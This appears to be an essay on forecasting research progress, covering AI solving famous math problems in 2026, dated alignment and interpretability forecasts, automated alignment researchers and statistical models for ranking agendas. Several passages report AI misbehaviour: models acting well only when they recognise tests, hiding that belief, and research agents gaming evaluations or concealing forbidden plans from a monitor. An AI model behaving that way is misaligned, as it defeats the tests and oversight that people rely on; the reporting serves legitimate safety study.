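In March 2025 Daniel Litt, a number theorist and algebraic geometer at the University of Toronto, offered a bet to Tamay Besiroglu, a founder of the AI company Mechanize. Litt gave three-to-one odds that by 2030 AI would not be able to write papers on its own that matched the best few of 2025, at a cost comparable to human experts. Someone who offers those odds should be at least 75% confident. In a February 2026 essay, Litt wrote that he now expected to lose.

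Shortly before the essay, he explained his view at more length in an interview with Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. He thought that within the next year AI might resolve some "mildly interesting" conjectures, meaning ones that somebody had stated in print, that at least one person cared about and that someone had spent a few hours thinking about. He suspected this had already happened. But he found the models not very good at algebraic geometry and number theory, and he doubted that they had solved any problem that needed creativity. He thought their biggest obstacle was that they could not do any task that takes a person six months. Once they could do software projects on that scale, he would not be surprised if they also produced high-quality mathematics.

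Litt was right about the direction of progress but far too cautious about its speed. Erdős's unit distance conjecture was disproved within months, and the most famous problem in number theory was solved before the end of the year. Litt had followed AI mathematics closely and publicly revised his forecasts when the evidence changed, so most researchers' forecasts about their own fields are probably worse.

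In the same interview, Litt said that people can predict quite well when some problems will be solved. Some questions in number theory come down to a search, such as finding three cubes that add up to a given whole number, and mathematicians know roughly how much computing each case needs. His colleagues have used Moore's law, the steady growth in computing power, to predict the year in which a problem would become feasible, and he calls their predictions reasonably accurate. They knew in advance which resource was missing and how fast it was growing, so they were predicting growth in computing power more than progress in mathematics.

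### Whether the order survived

Forecasters who got the dates wrong might still have put the problems in the right order. To check, one could compare a difficulty ranking made before 2026 with the order in which the problems were solved. Nobody seems to have published such a test.

One possible ranking comes from Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark of open problems, which sorts them into tiers of significance based on mathematicians' opinions. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) gives three reasons for the collection: to separate important results from minor ones, to provide a fixed set of problems for counting AI's successes, and to notice if AI starts developing new theory instead of applying known techniques. It does not compare the tiers with the order of solution. In early August, Understanding AI noted that AI had solved three of the 50, "weighted toward the less interesting side".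 That fits the idea that lesser problems are solved first, but three cases are very few, and they predate most of the wave.

October's results suggest the opposite. They include 90 problems from ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026), which ranks problems by importance using comparisons made by language models. Even if OpenAI tried all 500, it solved 18% of them. It solved at most 8% of the others (282 of at least 3,500). If these counts are right, important problems were more than twice as likely to be solved as less important ones. But more important problems aren't necessarily harder, and ProofAtlas warns that its ranking is not a forecast of which problems will be solved next. Important problems also have a larger literature for a model to draw on.

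Difficulty is also hard to rank in advance. Litt remarks that the best way to judge it may be to look at the proof afterwards, but that this is dangerous because people are tempted to decide that whatever AI has just solved was never very hard. A list fixed beforehand avoids that temptation. *TCS500 benchmark*, by Koucký and Rozhoň, lists problems in theoretical computer science that were open on 1 January 2026, with nested sets of the top 50, 100 and 200 and the earliest public date of each solution. Someone could use these data to test whether the top 50 stayed open longer than the rest.

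The Millennium problems now allow a small test. In February 2026, ten traders were betting on Manifold's *Which Millenium Problems will be among the last 3 to be solved?* Their prices imply an order in which the problems will be solved, starting with the one least likely to be among the last three.

| Problem | Chance of being among the last three | Status in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes | 17% | Solved in September |
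| Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer | 34% | Open |
| Yang–Mills | 46% | Open |
| Riemann | 58% | Solved in November |
| Hodge | 64% | Open |
| P versus NP | 67% | Open |

The status column counts a problem as solved when a solution appeared. The Clay Institute takes longer to do so, and MathWorld's *Millennium Prize Problems* lists the institute's status for both Navier–Stokes and Riemann as "active". There is little doubt about the Riemann proof. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that it consists of 17 million lines in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step, and that independent mathematicians confirmed it with several checkers within a day.

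The order of nine pairs of problems is now known, because Navier–Stokes was solved before Riemann and both were solved before the four problems that are still open. The traders ordered seven of the nine pairs correctly, but they wrongly expected Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer and Yang–Mills to be solved before Riemann. A random ranking would get at least seven pairs right one time in five.

Another small market put the first two problems to be solved in the right order. In October 2025, the prices in Manifold's *Which Millennium Prize problem will be solved in the year 2025*, which covered only solutions found with AI's help, were 4% for Navier–Stokes, 2% for Riemann and 1% for each of the others listed. None was solved in 2025, but Navier–Stokes was solved the next year, followed by Riemann. With five problems on the list, a random guess would name the first two in order one time in 20. However,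 the gaps between 1%, 2% and 4% are tiny, and four months later the other market had moved Riemann down to fourth. The mathematical evidence suggests some skill at ranking problems, mostly at picking which would be solved first, but there is too little evidence to tell how much.

### When the solver changes

The old base rate described how quickly human mathematicians solved famous problems. It held reasonably well from 1992 to 2025 and for the first 26 years of the Millennium problems, while people kept doing mathematics in much the same way. It failed within months once AI began solving problems. A long record of failed attempts showed that a problem was hard for people, but this turned out to be weak evidence of how hard it was for AI.

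A forecaster could have allowed for this by estimating when AI would become good at research mathematics. Suppose she uses the old rate of 0.6% a year until then, and afterwards the rate of the 2026 wave, at which about a third of the remaining problems are solved every six months. If she gives AI a 2% chance each year of reaching that point, a given famous problem has a 10% chance of being solved within five years. That rises to 33% if the yearly chance is 10%, and to 66% if it is 30%. The old rate alone gives 3%. Nearly all the uncertainty is now about AI rather than the details of the problem. The same would be true of an alignment agenda if AI could do its research.

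Such a forecast also needs a rate for the period after the change, and forecasters may set it too high. Mowshowitz reports that in the week after the Riemann proof, the price of a real-money bet that someone would settle P versus NP before 2028 rose from 5% to more than 50%. The wave's average rate gives 57% for the same period, so the traders were in effect treating P versus NP as a typical famous problem. Mowshowitz thinks 5% had been too low but that the traders overreacted. They probably did, because AI solved the easier third of the list first, and the remaining problems are likely to be harder for it.

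## How have dated forecasts for alignment agendas turned out?

Alignment researchers have no fixed list of problems like the Clay Institute's, and betting markets have rarely covered their results. Their forecasts appear in plans, essays and announcements of new teams. Only a few include a date or a probability, and some of those are goals rather than predictions. But people who publish a dated goal presumably think they have a fair chance of meeting it.

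### Four years for superalignment

In July 2023 Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike announced a team at OpenAI that would try "to solve the core technical challenges of superalignment in four years". Superalignment was their word for aligning AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. Sutskever and Leike called the goal incredibly ambitious and did not guarantee success. They planned to start by building an automated alignment researcher about as good as a human one, then run it on a huge scale.

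They also said that, to succeed, the team would need evidence and arguments that convinced the machine learning and safety communities. Those communities are large and often disagree, but specifying who would judge success makes this forecast easier to score than most in the field.

The team lasted ten months. In December 2023 it published a study of weak-to-strong generalisation, testing whether a strong model can learn to do a task well from a weaker model's flawed labels, as future models may have to learn from people. In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike left, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its members to other groups. Leike wrote that his team had struggled to get computing power, and Fortune reported that OpenAI never gave it the promised 20%.

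The deadline is July 2027, so the forecast has not strictly failed, but nobody has yet convinced the two communities, and the team that was supposed to do it no longer exists. We can learn little from this about how hard the research was, because the company ended the attempt before the research could fail. Any forecast about a programme has to allow for the risk that it will be closed or redirected. If that risk is 20% each year, a team has only a 41% chance of lasting four years, so even a team that was certain to succeed if left alone should put its chance of finishing at no more than 41%.

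A different company may still achieve part of the plan on time. Leike moved to Anthropic, and in 2026 he co-wrote a study in which AI agents did research on the weak-to-strong problem.

### Two opposite forecasts about theory

In *The Plan*, published in December 2021, John Wentworth proposed to sort out what he called our fundamental confusions about agency, and then build an AI that correctly learns human values and acts on them. He gave this a "better than a 50/50 chance of working in time". His gut estimate of the median time until artificial general intelligence (AGI) was perhaps 10 to 15 years.

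He also made two nearer-term forecasts, the first being that the field, or at least his own part of it, would go from preparadigmatic to having a workable paradigm in about five years. The second was that in the first half of 2022 he would, he expected or hoped, be ready to demonstrate efficient algorithms for extracting a system's abstractions, which engineers could then apply to interpretability. An abstraction here is a high-level concept such as "tree", as opposed to the atoms that make up the tree. He wanted a device that would measure abstractions as reliably as a thermometer measures temperature, so that people could test by experiment whether a network has a concept of human values.

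Wentworth expected faster progress than earlier theorists because he thought they had asked slightly the wrong questions. They tried to design an AI with good properties, such as goals that stay stable when it rewrites itself. He wanted to understand agents in general, including bacteria, markets and cats, because a general theory could draw on far more data. He had less support for the five-year figure, which he based on "eyeballing the current rate of progress" and a feeling for how close the field's concepts were to what it needed.

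The demonstration does not seem to have happened in 2022, but in an update that December, Wentworth was slightly more optimistic. He disclosed that he had privately estimated eight years, about three to settle the core concepts and five to get from theory to practice, and he judged that the first year had gone roughly as expected. He had also made learning human values in full a long-term aim, and wanted to find out which nearer-term aims, such as an AI that accepts correction, fit naturally into a network's own concepts. In 2024 he was still publishing updates and working on the theory of abstraction.

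Wentworth's five-year forecast period ends this month. Most other people have not adopted his paradigm, but he had allowed for that, so it does not refute him. But if a paradigm can exist without a community that accepts it, outsiders cannot check whether it arrived on time. The instrument he described would be a better test, and researchers who now examine a network's concepts mostly use tools that do not come from his theory.

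The headline probability is harder still to score because it combines a payoff time with an AI timeline. Suppose the plan was certain to work in exactly eight years, and AGI had a constant hazard rate with a median arrival time of 12.5 years, the middle of his range. The plan would have a 64% chance of finishing first. If the median for AGI fell to five years, that chance would drop to 33%, even though the research was the same.

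The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that had worked on the theory of agency for about a decade, reached the opposite view. In a January 2024 strategy update, its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, wrote that the alignment field was very unlikely to progress quickly enough to prevent human extinction. MIRI moved its main effort to policy and public communication, hoping that governments would halt the development of smarter-than-human AI and so give researchers more time. It could draw on its own experience, since Nate Soares, who ran it at the time, had written in 2020 that a research push begun in 2017 had largely failed.

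MIRI named no date, and its forecast is conditional on governments failing to intervene. If smarter-than-human AI arrives and people are still around to check, MIRI was probably too pessimistic. If it was right, there may be nobody left to confirm it, so people who forecast an event like this get almost no feedback that could improve their next forecast.

### What interpretability was supposed to deliver

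Interpretability is the agenda with the most results in use, so it offers the best chance to compare forecasts with outcomes. In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company's goal was to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He also said he would bet strongly that within five to ten years interpretability would be a sophisticated and reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced AI, much like a brain scan.

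"By 2027" could mean that the goal is due in a few weeks or at the end of next year. On the earlier reading, it will probably be missed. Lindsey reports that Anthropic already runs production monitors based on tools for reading a model's internal activity, but that these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The later reading leaves a year, but scoring the goal would still require knowing how many problems a model has, including those nobody has found. Researchers can partly get around this by planting faults and testing whether others find them. In March 2025 an Anthropic team trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four other teams to find out what was wrong with it, and three succeeded.

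Much of the early optimism rested on sparse autoencoders. At each step, a network's internal activity is a long list of numbers, and a single number usually plays a part in many unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder learns a large dictionary of directions d₁, d₂, d₃ and so on, and approximates the list x as

x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

where only a few of the weights f are above zero for any given input. If each direction stands for something a person can name, the few active ones amount to a readable description. Anthropic's paper *Towards Monosemanticity* showed in October 2023 that this could work on a tiny network, and many teams, including Google DeepMind's, spent much of 2024 improving it.

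Nanda and colleagues now regret how they measured their progress. They hoped to find an interpretable description of any activity in any model, and they feel that in the first six months after the Anthropic paper they learned little about whether this was possible. They learned much more once they made predictions that could fail. One was that a classifier built on a sparse autoencoder's interpretable features would work better on unfamiliar data than an ordinary classifier. They tested this forecast, and it seems to have been largely false. Sparse autoencoders also did poorly at making models forget chosen knowledge.

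DeepMind's team published its negative results in March 2025 and made sparse autoencoders a lower priority, some 17 months after the paper that started the excitement about them. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) lists both that post and the team's December post announcing a broader change of course, which came about two years after the original paper. Nanda and colleagues believe they could have reached their conclusion sooner by using practical tests from the start. They think the technique has some use, but not enough to justify how much work the field was putting into it, and they can't rule out that complete understanding would come with more time.

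### What paid off instead

Some of the useful results came from simpler methods. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, Anthropic ran its usual tests of misaligned behaviour, and the rate had fallen to 0%. But the model had become much better at recognising tests, and behaved well when it recognised one. Lindsey's team found a direction in the model's activity that corresponded to suspecting a test. When they subtracted it and ran the tests again, the model misbehaved about 8% of the time.

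Nanda described this as an influential case in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, the day after his team's post. The method, called steering, doesn't need a full dictionary of the network's concepts. Sparse autoencoders did not beat it on this task, although researchers had hoped the autoencoders would find cleaner directions.

Sparse autoencoders instead proved good at finding things nobody had thought to look for. Researchers used them to discover that models represent whether they know facts about a person or place. They also helped teams extract a hidden goal and notice a model planning ahead. When researchers already know what they want to study, Nanda and colleagues recommend building a dataset for it instead.

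A later tool does not use the dictionary approach. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a language model together. One copy describes a piece of internal activity in words, and the other tries to rebuild the activity from that description alone. The training rewards accurate rebuilding, not readable or true text, but the descriptions tend to be readable and informative, and they become more informative as training continues. In the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the tool revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested and did not say so.

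The tool is trained to reconstruct accurately, and DeepMind's team had found reconstruction accuracy very hard to interpret as a measure of progress. The difference is that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also ran a practical test, in which AI agents had to work out what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model. Agents with the tool did better than those without it, and could succeed even without seeing the model's training data.

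In October 2023, as with the prize for finding longitude, it was easier to forecast that a goal would be met than that a particular method would succeed. A prediction that some interpretability method would help audit a leading model before release within two years would have come true shortly before the deadline, but a prediction that sparse autoencoders would give a complete account of a large model within three years would have been wrong.

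Lindsey's change of course includes a new forecast of the same broad kind. The forecast specifies no method and gives a period from immediately to June 2028 in which the team's work is likely to help. It is fairly safe because tools are already in use. The harder part is about investigations into why a model misbehaved, which often depend on what the model was "thinking" at the time. Those investigations will be useful only if the tools are right about the particular incident, not just on average.

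Anthropic also made a narrower forecast about interpretability. In February 2026 it set a goal of including interpretability findings in its assessments of each significantly more capable model by 1 October, in a way that revealed more than the model's behaviour alone did. It had moderate confidence in this part of the goal and high confidence in the rest, which included thoroughly testing its own arguments that its models were safe. The interpretability part went better than the testing, despite Anthropic's lower confidence in it. By October all its recent system cards, the reports it publishes with new models, included interpretability evidence, but it had tested its safety arguments less extensively than it had intended.

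### Automated researchers and measurable problems

All these forecasters except Sutskever and Leike assumed that people would do most of the research. Sutskever and Leike assumed that machines would soon take over. In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues reported in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that AI agents working on the weak-to-strong problem could propose ideas, run experiments and improve on them, and that the agents outperformed human researchers. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) presents the work as a test of whether language models can help alignment research keep up with progress in AI.

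The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that nine copies of Claude came close to a perfect score in five days. The winning method brought no statistically significant improvement when Anthropic applied it to its own production model, so on this evidence it has not yet paid off. The agents also repeatedly tried to game the evaluation, and Anthropic accepts that the task suited automation unusually well.

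A larger experiment followed. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, picked ten faults that existing benchmarks can measure, including deception, flattery, invented facts and obeying harmful requests. For each, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read the literature, wrote up a method before seeing any results, and trained a small open model for about half an hour. A separate program scored the model, and the agent tried again. On each benchmark the score was the share of the possible improvement achieved:

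(score − starting score)/(perfect score − starting score)

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares across three to five benchmarks. A method that closed 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third would score zero, which discouraged narrow tricks. The scorer also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

According to Anthropic, the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap and improved results on another benchmark that the agents had never seen. For comparison, 28 researchers with AI safety experience each spent up to eight hours devising methods, producing 30 ideas for seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to pass it. At about $4 an hour per agent, those hours cost about $130 in model use, less than the $150 a researcher earned in an hour.

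Chen and colleagues don't consider this a fair contest. The researchers never saw how their ideas performed and couldn't improve them, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which scored well by luck. They add that researchers at leading companies might have done better with more time and resources. In a fairer test of human guidance, agents that started from one of the researchers' ideas did no better than agents that started from their own. The supply of human ideas no longer seems to limit the pace of progress on problems of this sort.

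They came closer to practical use in another test, where Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the version it produced scored 65% on an automated audit of all ten faults, compared with 72% for the released model, which had Anthropic's full training. That is impressive for about 2,400 training examples, but Sonnet 5 had been optimising its score on that kind of audit, so the gap may be wider in ordinary use.

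Anthropic's work on jailbreaks shows a similar speed-up. Its automated system took 24 to 48 hours to match or beat the best human submission in all 24 comparisons, while the bug bounty had taken weeks to months.

This is good evidence that payoff times are getting shorter for measurable problems, but searching for a fix is only part of the wait. Suppose a team needs four months to build good benchmarks for a fault, six months to find a fix, and two months to check that it works in a real product. If agents cut the six months to two days, the total falls from 12 months to about six. Agents make almost no difference if nobody knows how to build the benchmarks.

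Chen and colleagues acknowledge this limit. Some faults have no benchmark because they are new, or because they were too minor in weaker models to be worth measuring. Others may show up only when a model works on its own for days, so each attempt takes far longer to score. They also found that agents that optimised a single benchmark did not get results that generalised, so someone has to devise several good measures of each fault. Nobody has even one good measure for a theory of agency.

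Measurement also helps catch cheating. A monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods as cheating. In most cases an agent had re-run the same method hoping for a luckier score, but some agents copied a benchmark's format into their training data or tried to hide a forbidden plan from the reviewer. Fixed rules and hidden tests kept all 39 methods out of the reported results. The same behaviour would be much harder to catch in the fuzzy tasks that worry Bowkis and colleagues.

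### How much the record can show

| Forecast | Made | Due | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wentworth: abstraction algorithms ready to demonstrate | December 2021 | Mid-2022 | Apparently missed |
| Wentworth: a workable paradigm | December 2021 | About now | No agreed test |
| Wentworth: the whole plan works in time, better than 50% | December 2021 | Arrival of AGI | Open |
| OpenAI: core challenges of superalignment solved | July 2023 | July 2027 | Not met, team dissolved |
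| MIRI: alignment research very unlikely to succeed in time | January 2024 | Arrival of smarter-than-human AI | Open |
| DeepMind: classifiers built on sparse autoencoders cope better with new data | By early 2025 | No date | Mostly false |
| Amodei: interpretability reliably detects most model problems | April 2025 | 2027 | Not met, no agreed test |
| Anthropic: interpretability adds to model assessments, moderate confidence | February 2026 | October 2026 | Met, by its own account |
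| Anthropic: thorough testing of its safety arguments, high confidence | February 2026 | October 2026 | Partly met |
| Anthropic: jailbreak finder matches the bug bounty, moderate confidence | February 2026 | January 2027 | Met early |

Only five of the ten forecasts can be scored so far, with two successes, two failures and one partial success. That is far too few to measure anyone's calibration. Suppose we want to know whether such forecasts come true 60% of the time or 30%. The five results favour 30% by odds of only 1.3 to 1 if the partial success counts as a failure, and 60% by 2.6 to 1 if it counts as a success. Which way it counts depends on how one person at Anthropic would describe the thoroughness of a set of tests.

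In all three of the forecasts that were wholly or partly met, a company with a large staff had less than a year to extend work it was already doing. Those forecasts are closer to engineering schedules than to predictions of when a preparadigmatic field will produce an answer. No forecast with a horizon of two years or more has come true yet, though most still have time left.

Long-range programmes also tend to change before anyone can score them. OpenAI closed its team, DeepMind and Anthropic moved away from complete understanding, MIRI turned to policy, and Wentworth revised his target after a year. In several of these cases the change was probably wise. But anyone forecasting when an agenda will succeed should also consider that the people involved may start doing something else, which over four or five years may well be more likely than either success or failure.

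Most of these forecasters also needed something from their readers, which is another reason for caution. Sutskever and Leike were recruiting, Amodei wanted other companies to put more people on interpretability, and Wentworth was an independent researcher who relied on grants. A researcher who publishes a 10% chance of success will find it harder to raise money than one who publishes 50%, so the forecasts that become well known are likely to be too optimistic even if every forecaster is sincere. The incentive can also favour pessimism, since MIRI's pessimism was also its case for funding policy work.

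Companies that set their own goals also judge whether they have met them. Anthropic (2026) promises to try not to weaken a goal merely because it can't carry it out. Outsiders can check this in its public archive of old goals, which includes the original wording and every change of date. The archive shows that one security project slipped from May to September after the company moved the project's staff to more urgent work. In October Anthropic retired its main alignment goal, and it has not yet replaced it with another dated goal. It says it is still considering which goals are most effective for alignment.

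## Can agendas be ranked when their dates cannot be given?

So far nobody has a good record of predicting, more than a year or so ahead, when alignment research will pay off. People who want to match agendas to a deadline can still make the weaker claim that they know roughly which agendas will pay off sooner.

### A monitor and a theory

Suppose one team is building a monitor based on a technique that already works on current models, and another is looking for a theory of agency. Both projects have constant hazard rates, with an average payoff time of 5 years for the monitor and 20 for the theory. Nobody can give a useful date for either. The middle 80% of outcomes runs from about six months to 12 years for the monitor, and from 2 to 46 years for the theory.

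The ranges overlap for most of a decade, but the monitor is much more likely to come first. Its hazard rate is 20% a year and the theory's is 5%, so whenever the first of the two results arrives, the odds are four to one that it is the monitor. In terms of the average payoff times,

P(monitor first) = (theory's average)/(monitor's average + theory's average) = 20/25 = 80%

Even a forecaster who knew both averages exactly could do no better than this. She would be wrong to say that the monitor will "surely" come first, since the theory comes first one time in five.

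A real forecaster has to guess the averages. Suppose her guesses are typically off by a factor of three. More exactly, the logarithm of each guess follows a bell curve around the logarithm of the true average, with a standard deviation σ = ln 3, so about two-thirds of her guesses fall between a third of the truth and three times the truth. If her two errors are independent, she puts the averages in the right order with probability

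Φ(ln(20/5)/(σ√2)) = Φ(0.89) = 81%

where Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution, and the √2 is there because both guesses contain errors. The agenda she judges faster then pays off first with probability

0.81 × 0.80 + 0.19 × 0.20 = 69%

The second term covers cases where she gets the order wrong but is lucky. The answer depends heavily on how far apart the agendas really are.

| Ratio of the true averages | Forecaster orders the averages correctly | Truly faster agenda pays off first | Agenda judged faster pays off first |
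|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 60% | 60% | 52% |
| 2 | 67% | 67% | 56% |
| 4 | 81% | 80% | 69% |
| 10 | 93% | 91% | 85% |

At a ratio of 1.5 the ranking is almost useless. This may partly explain why NIH review panels put pairs of grants in the right order only 54% of the time. The grants had all passed a demanding selection, so they were probably quite similar. A forecaster may be able to rank a monitor against a theory of agency, but probably not five kinds of monitor against each other.

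The example is too pessimistic in one respect, because forecasters often make the same mistake in all their estimates. An error that lengthens or shortens every estimate by the same factor doesn't change their order, which is the main reason agendas can be ranked even when their dates can't be predicted. If half the variance in the forecaster's errors is common to both guesses, she gets the order right 90% of the time instead of 81%, and the agenda she judges faster pays off first 74% of the time.

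The example assumes that both agendas will eventually succeed, which is too optimistic. If there is a 30% chance that the monitor relies on a false idea and will never work, it comes first only 56% of the time.

### What could justify a ranking

Someone who ranks the monitor ahead of the theory needs reasons that don't depend on already knowing the dates. One possible reason is that fewer unsolved steps remain. If every step has a constant hazard rate and an average length of m years, the standard deviation of its length is also m. For k independent steps the variances add up, so the total has a mean of km and a standard deviation of m√k. The relative spread is therefore

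m√k/(km) = 1/√k

If steps are independent and their durations are exponentially distributed with equal averages, the standard deviation of the total time is 100% of its average for one step, 50% for four and 25% for sixteen. Long chains of small steps are therefore easier to date than single large steps, and easier to rank. If the monitor and the theory each took four equal steps, with average totals still 5 and 20 years, the monitor would come first 97% of the time, compared with 80% if each took one step.

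The forecaster can rank two agendas without knowing how long a step takes, as long as steps in both take about equally long. Suppose the monitor needs two more steps and the theory eight. Each completed step is equally likely to belong to either agenda. The theory finishes first only if at least eight of the first nine completed steps are its own, which happens 2% of the time.

Another reason to expect one agenda to pay off before another is that its ideas can already be tested. Researchers with a test can discard bad ideas quickly, and AI agents can now do much of the searching for good ones, as Anthropic's automated researchers did for faults that existing benchmarks can measure. If such agents made the monitor's hazard rate five times higher and did nothing for the theory, the monitor's chance of coming first would rise from 80% to 95%.

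Some work also has to wait for stronger models, because the problem it addresses doesn't appear in current ones. Suppose two agendas each take five years on average once people can start, but one can't start for three years. The agenda that can start now has a 45% chance of finishing before the other begins. If it doesn't, the two are equally likely to finish first, so its overall chance of finishing first is 1 − 0.55 × 0.5, or about 73%. A researcher can often tell whether an agenda faces such a wait, even without knowing how hard the research will be.

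How far people can divide the work matters too. Nate Soares has argued that alignment researchers do not "stack", meaning that four times as many skilled researchers would not finish in about a quarter of the time. He says that each new researcher with their own vision pursues a new direction, and that adding Wentworth to the field did not speed up the people already there. He thinks help from others might make such a researcher about twice as fast. He also says he tried several ways to get people who could each lead research to work in the same direction, and failed.

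A ranking can depend heavily on how much of the work several teams can share. Suppose two agendas would each take one team 20 years, but several teams could share 18 of those years of work in the first and only 5 in the second. With six teams on each, the first takes 2 + 18/6 = 5 years and the second takes 15 + 5/6, or nearly 16. With one team on each, they tie, so ranking them may require a forecast of how many teams will join.

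Soares gives a toy model in which every researcher's path would succeed after 30 years, so that no number of extra researchers brings the answer sooner. He admits that real paths differ in length and that more people therefore help at least a little. How much they help depends on the spread. If ten people follow separate paths with constant hazard rates and an average of 30 years, the first success comes after about three years. If each path consists of nine equal steps, it comes after about 17. Soares's worry is therefore most serious for agendas that resemble long chains of steps, which are also the ones that are easiest to date. (Both figures assume that every path leads to a solution, and he hopes only that at least one does.)

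### The record of technology forecasts

Rankings of research agendas have no track record, so the nearest evidence comes from checks of old technology forecasts. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute listed 100 innovations they thought very likely by the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, asked a panel to rate them. The panel judged fewer than half to be good and timely. Forecasts about computers and communication were about 80% correct, and no other field did better than 50%. Human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives were among the worst-rated.

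Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, points out that the Albright panel's ratings of Kahn and Wiener's forecasts are hard to interpret because nobody knows how obvious each forecast looked to experts in 1967. He also thinks Kahn and Wiener were hugely overconfident, since they seem to have expected 90 to 95% of their main list to come true. They also published a shorter list of 25 "less likely" possibilities, to which they gave roughly even odds. Scoring both lists would test whether they could at least tell the likelier innovations from the less likely ones, but Albright's panel rated only the main list.

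Forecasters did better in Kott and Perconti (2018), *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*. The two U.S. Army Research Laboratory researchers collected 81 forecasts from the 1990s about military technology in 2020, including some from a novel. Ten senior Army scientists judged how far each had come true, and the average score was 0.76 out of 1. Forecasts about sensing, computing and communication averaged 0.87, and those about weapons, armour and vehicles averaged 0.65.

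This is less impressive than it looks. A forecast counted as correct if the technology existed anywhere in the world by 2020, even experimentally, so a correct forecast could still have a date that was decades off. The list includes one forecast that electromagnetic guns would operate on aircraft and another that they would not be available on ground or air platforms, so one of the two had to be right. Kott and Perconti acknowledge that they didn't count technologies that nobody had predicted.

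Studies that require the date to be right report much lower figures. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye et al., 2013) counted a forecast as successful if the event happened within 30% of the forecast period on either side of the predicted date, or three years either way for a ten-year forecast. According to Kott and Perconti's summary, 38 to 39% of forecasts for up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14% of longer ones did. Fye and colleagues concluded that experts are best at predicting whether an event will happen, while quantitative methods are best at predicting when.

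Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, applied the same rule to 435 forecasts for ten years or more ahead, covering population, the economy and energy as well as technology. Between 33% and 36% passed at every horizon, which was better than uninformed guessing. The methods differed a lot:

| Method | Forecasts | Passed | Typical error implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extending quantitative trends | 80 | 48% | Factor of 1.6 |
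| All methods together | 435 | 35% | Factor of 2 |
| Asking experts | 61 | 16% | Factor of nearly 5 |

The last column is a rough calculation that assumes, as in the example of the monitor and the theory, that errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. It suggests that a factor of three is a reasonable guess for a forecaster of alignment research, and perhaps an optimistic one, since such a forecaster has few trends to extend. But all the expert forecasts came from a single 1964 RAND report, and Mullins could verify only 57% of the forecasts that were clear enough to assess. She also found no loss of accuracy beyond ten years, whereas the earlier study found a steep one.

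None of these results shows which of two technologies came first. But Mullins recorded the year of each forecast event that happened, so someone could use her data to count how many pairs the forecasters put in the right order. Coefficient Giving, the grant-maker that commissioned her work under its old name, Open Philanthropy, looked for other evaluations of long-range forecasts and found only a few, all with serious limitations. It decided that scoring more old forecasts itself would take more effort than the results were worth.

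### Predicting results and links between ideas

Social scientists have better data on a related skill, predicting how an experiment will turn out. DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025), in *Forecasting Social Science*, analysed 53,298 forecasts about 100 research projects, 66 of which had results. On average, forecasters overestimated the size of the effects, but the average forecast was still quite a good guide to the actual effect. People who rank agendas hope for the same pattern, where estimates are too high as a group but larger estimates still tend to go with larger effects.

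In the same data, however, experts in the field were no more accurate than other academics, and more confident forecasters were less accurate. *Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists* (2022) compared experts with simple rules, such as assuming that an attempt to change people's behaviour would have no effect, and the experts did no better. According to *Predicting replicability* (2021), accuracy varied from one project to another when researchers predicted which of 103 published findings in the social and behavioural sciences other teams could replicate. In all these cases, the forecasters at least knew what they were forecasting, because someone had already designed the experiment.

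*Hakken* (Besold, Akujuobi and colleagues, 2026) describes a Sony AI system that predicts unpublished relationships between biomedical concepts. The system represents the biomedical literature as a network of about 255,000 concepts, joined by relationships such as "this drug prevents this disease". To test it, the researchers trained it only on papers published up to 1990 and looked at the relationships that first appeared in each two-year period of the following decade. They repeated the test for 2000 and 2010.

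Besold and colleagues found that the share of new relationships the system had predicted fell steadily, by 8% over the ten years when they weighted every type of relationship equally. The fall was nearly the same from all three starting points. They conclude that predictability decays at a stable rate as the literature grows. If that held for other kinds of research, a forecaster could use past decades to estimate how quickly confidence in a prediction should fall as it reaches further ahead.

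They also checked the system's ranking, using a score that is high when the true relationships are near the top of its list. The score hardly changed over the decade. But the system sorts relationships by how likely they are to be true, so this result doesn't show that agendas can be ranked by how soon they will pay off. If the order is equally good for discoveries one year away and nine years away, it can't be separating early discoveries from late ones very well. Besold and colleagues say that the system doesn't predict when a relationship will appear, and that adding this would be valuable.

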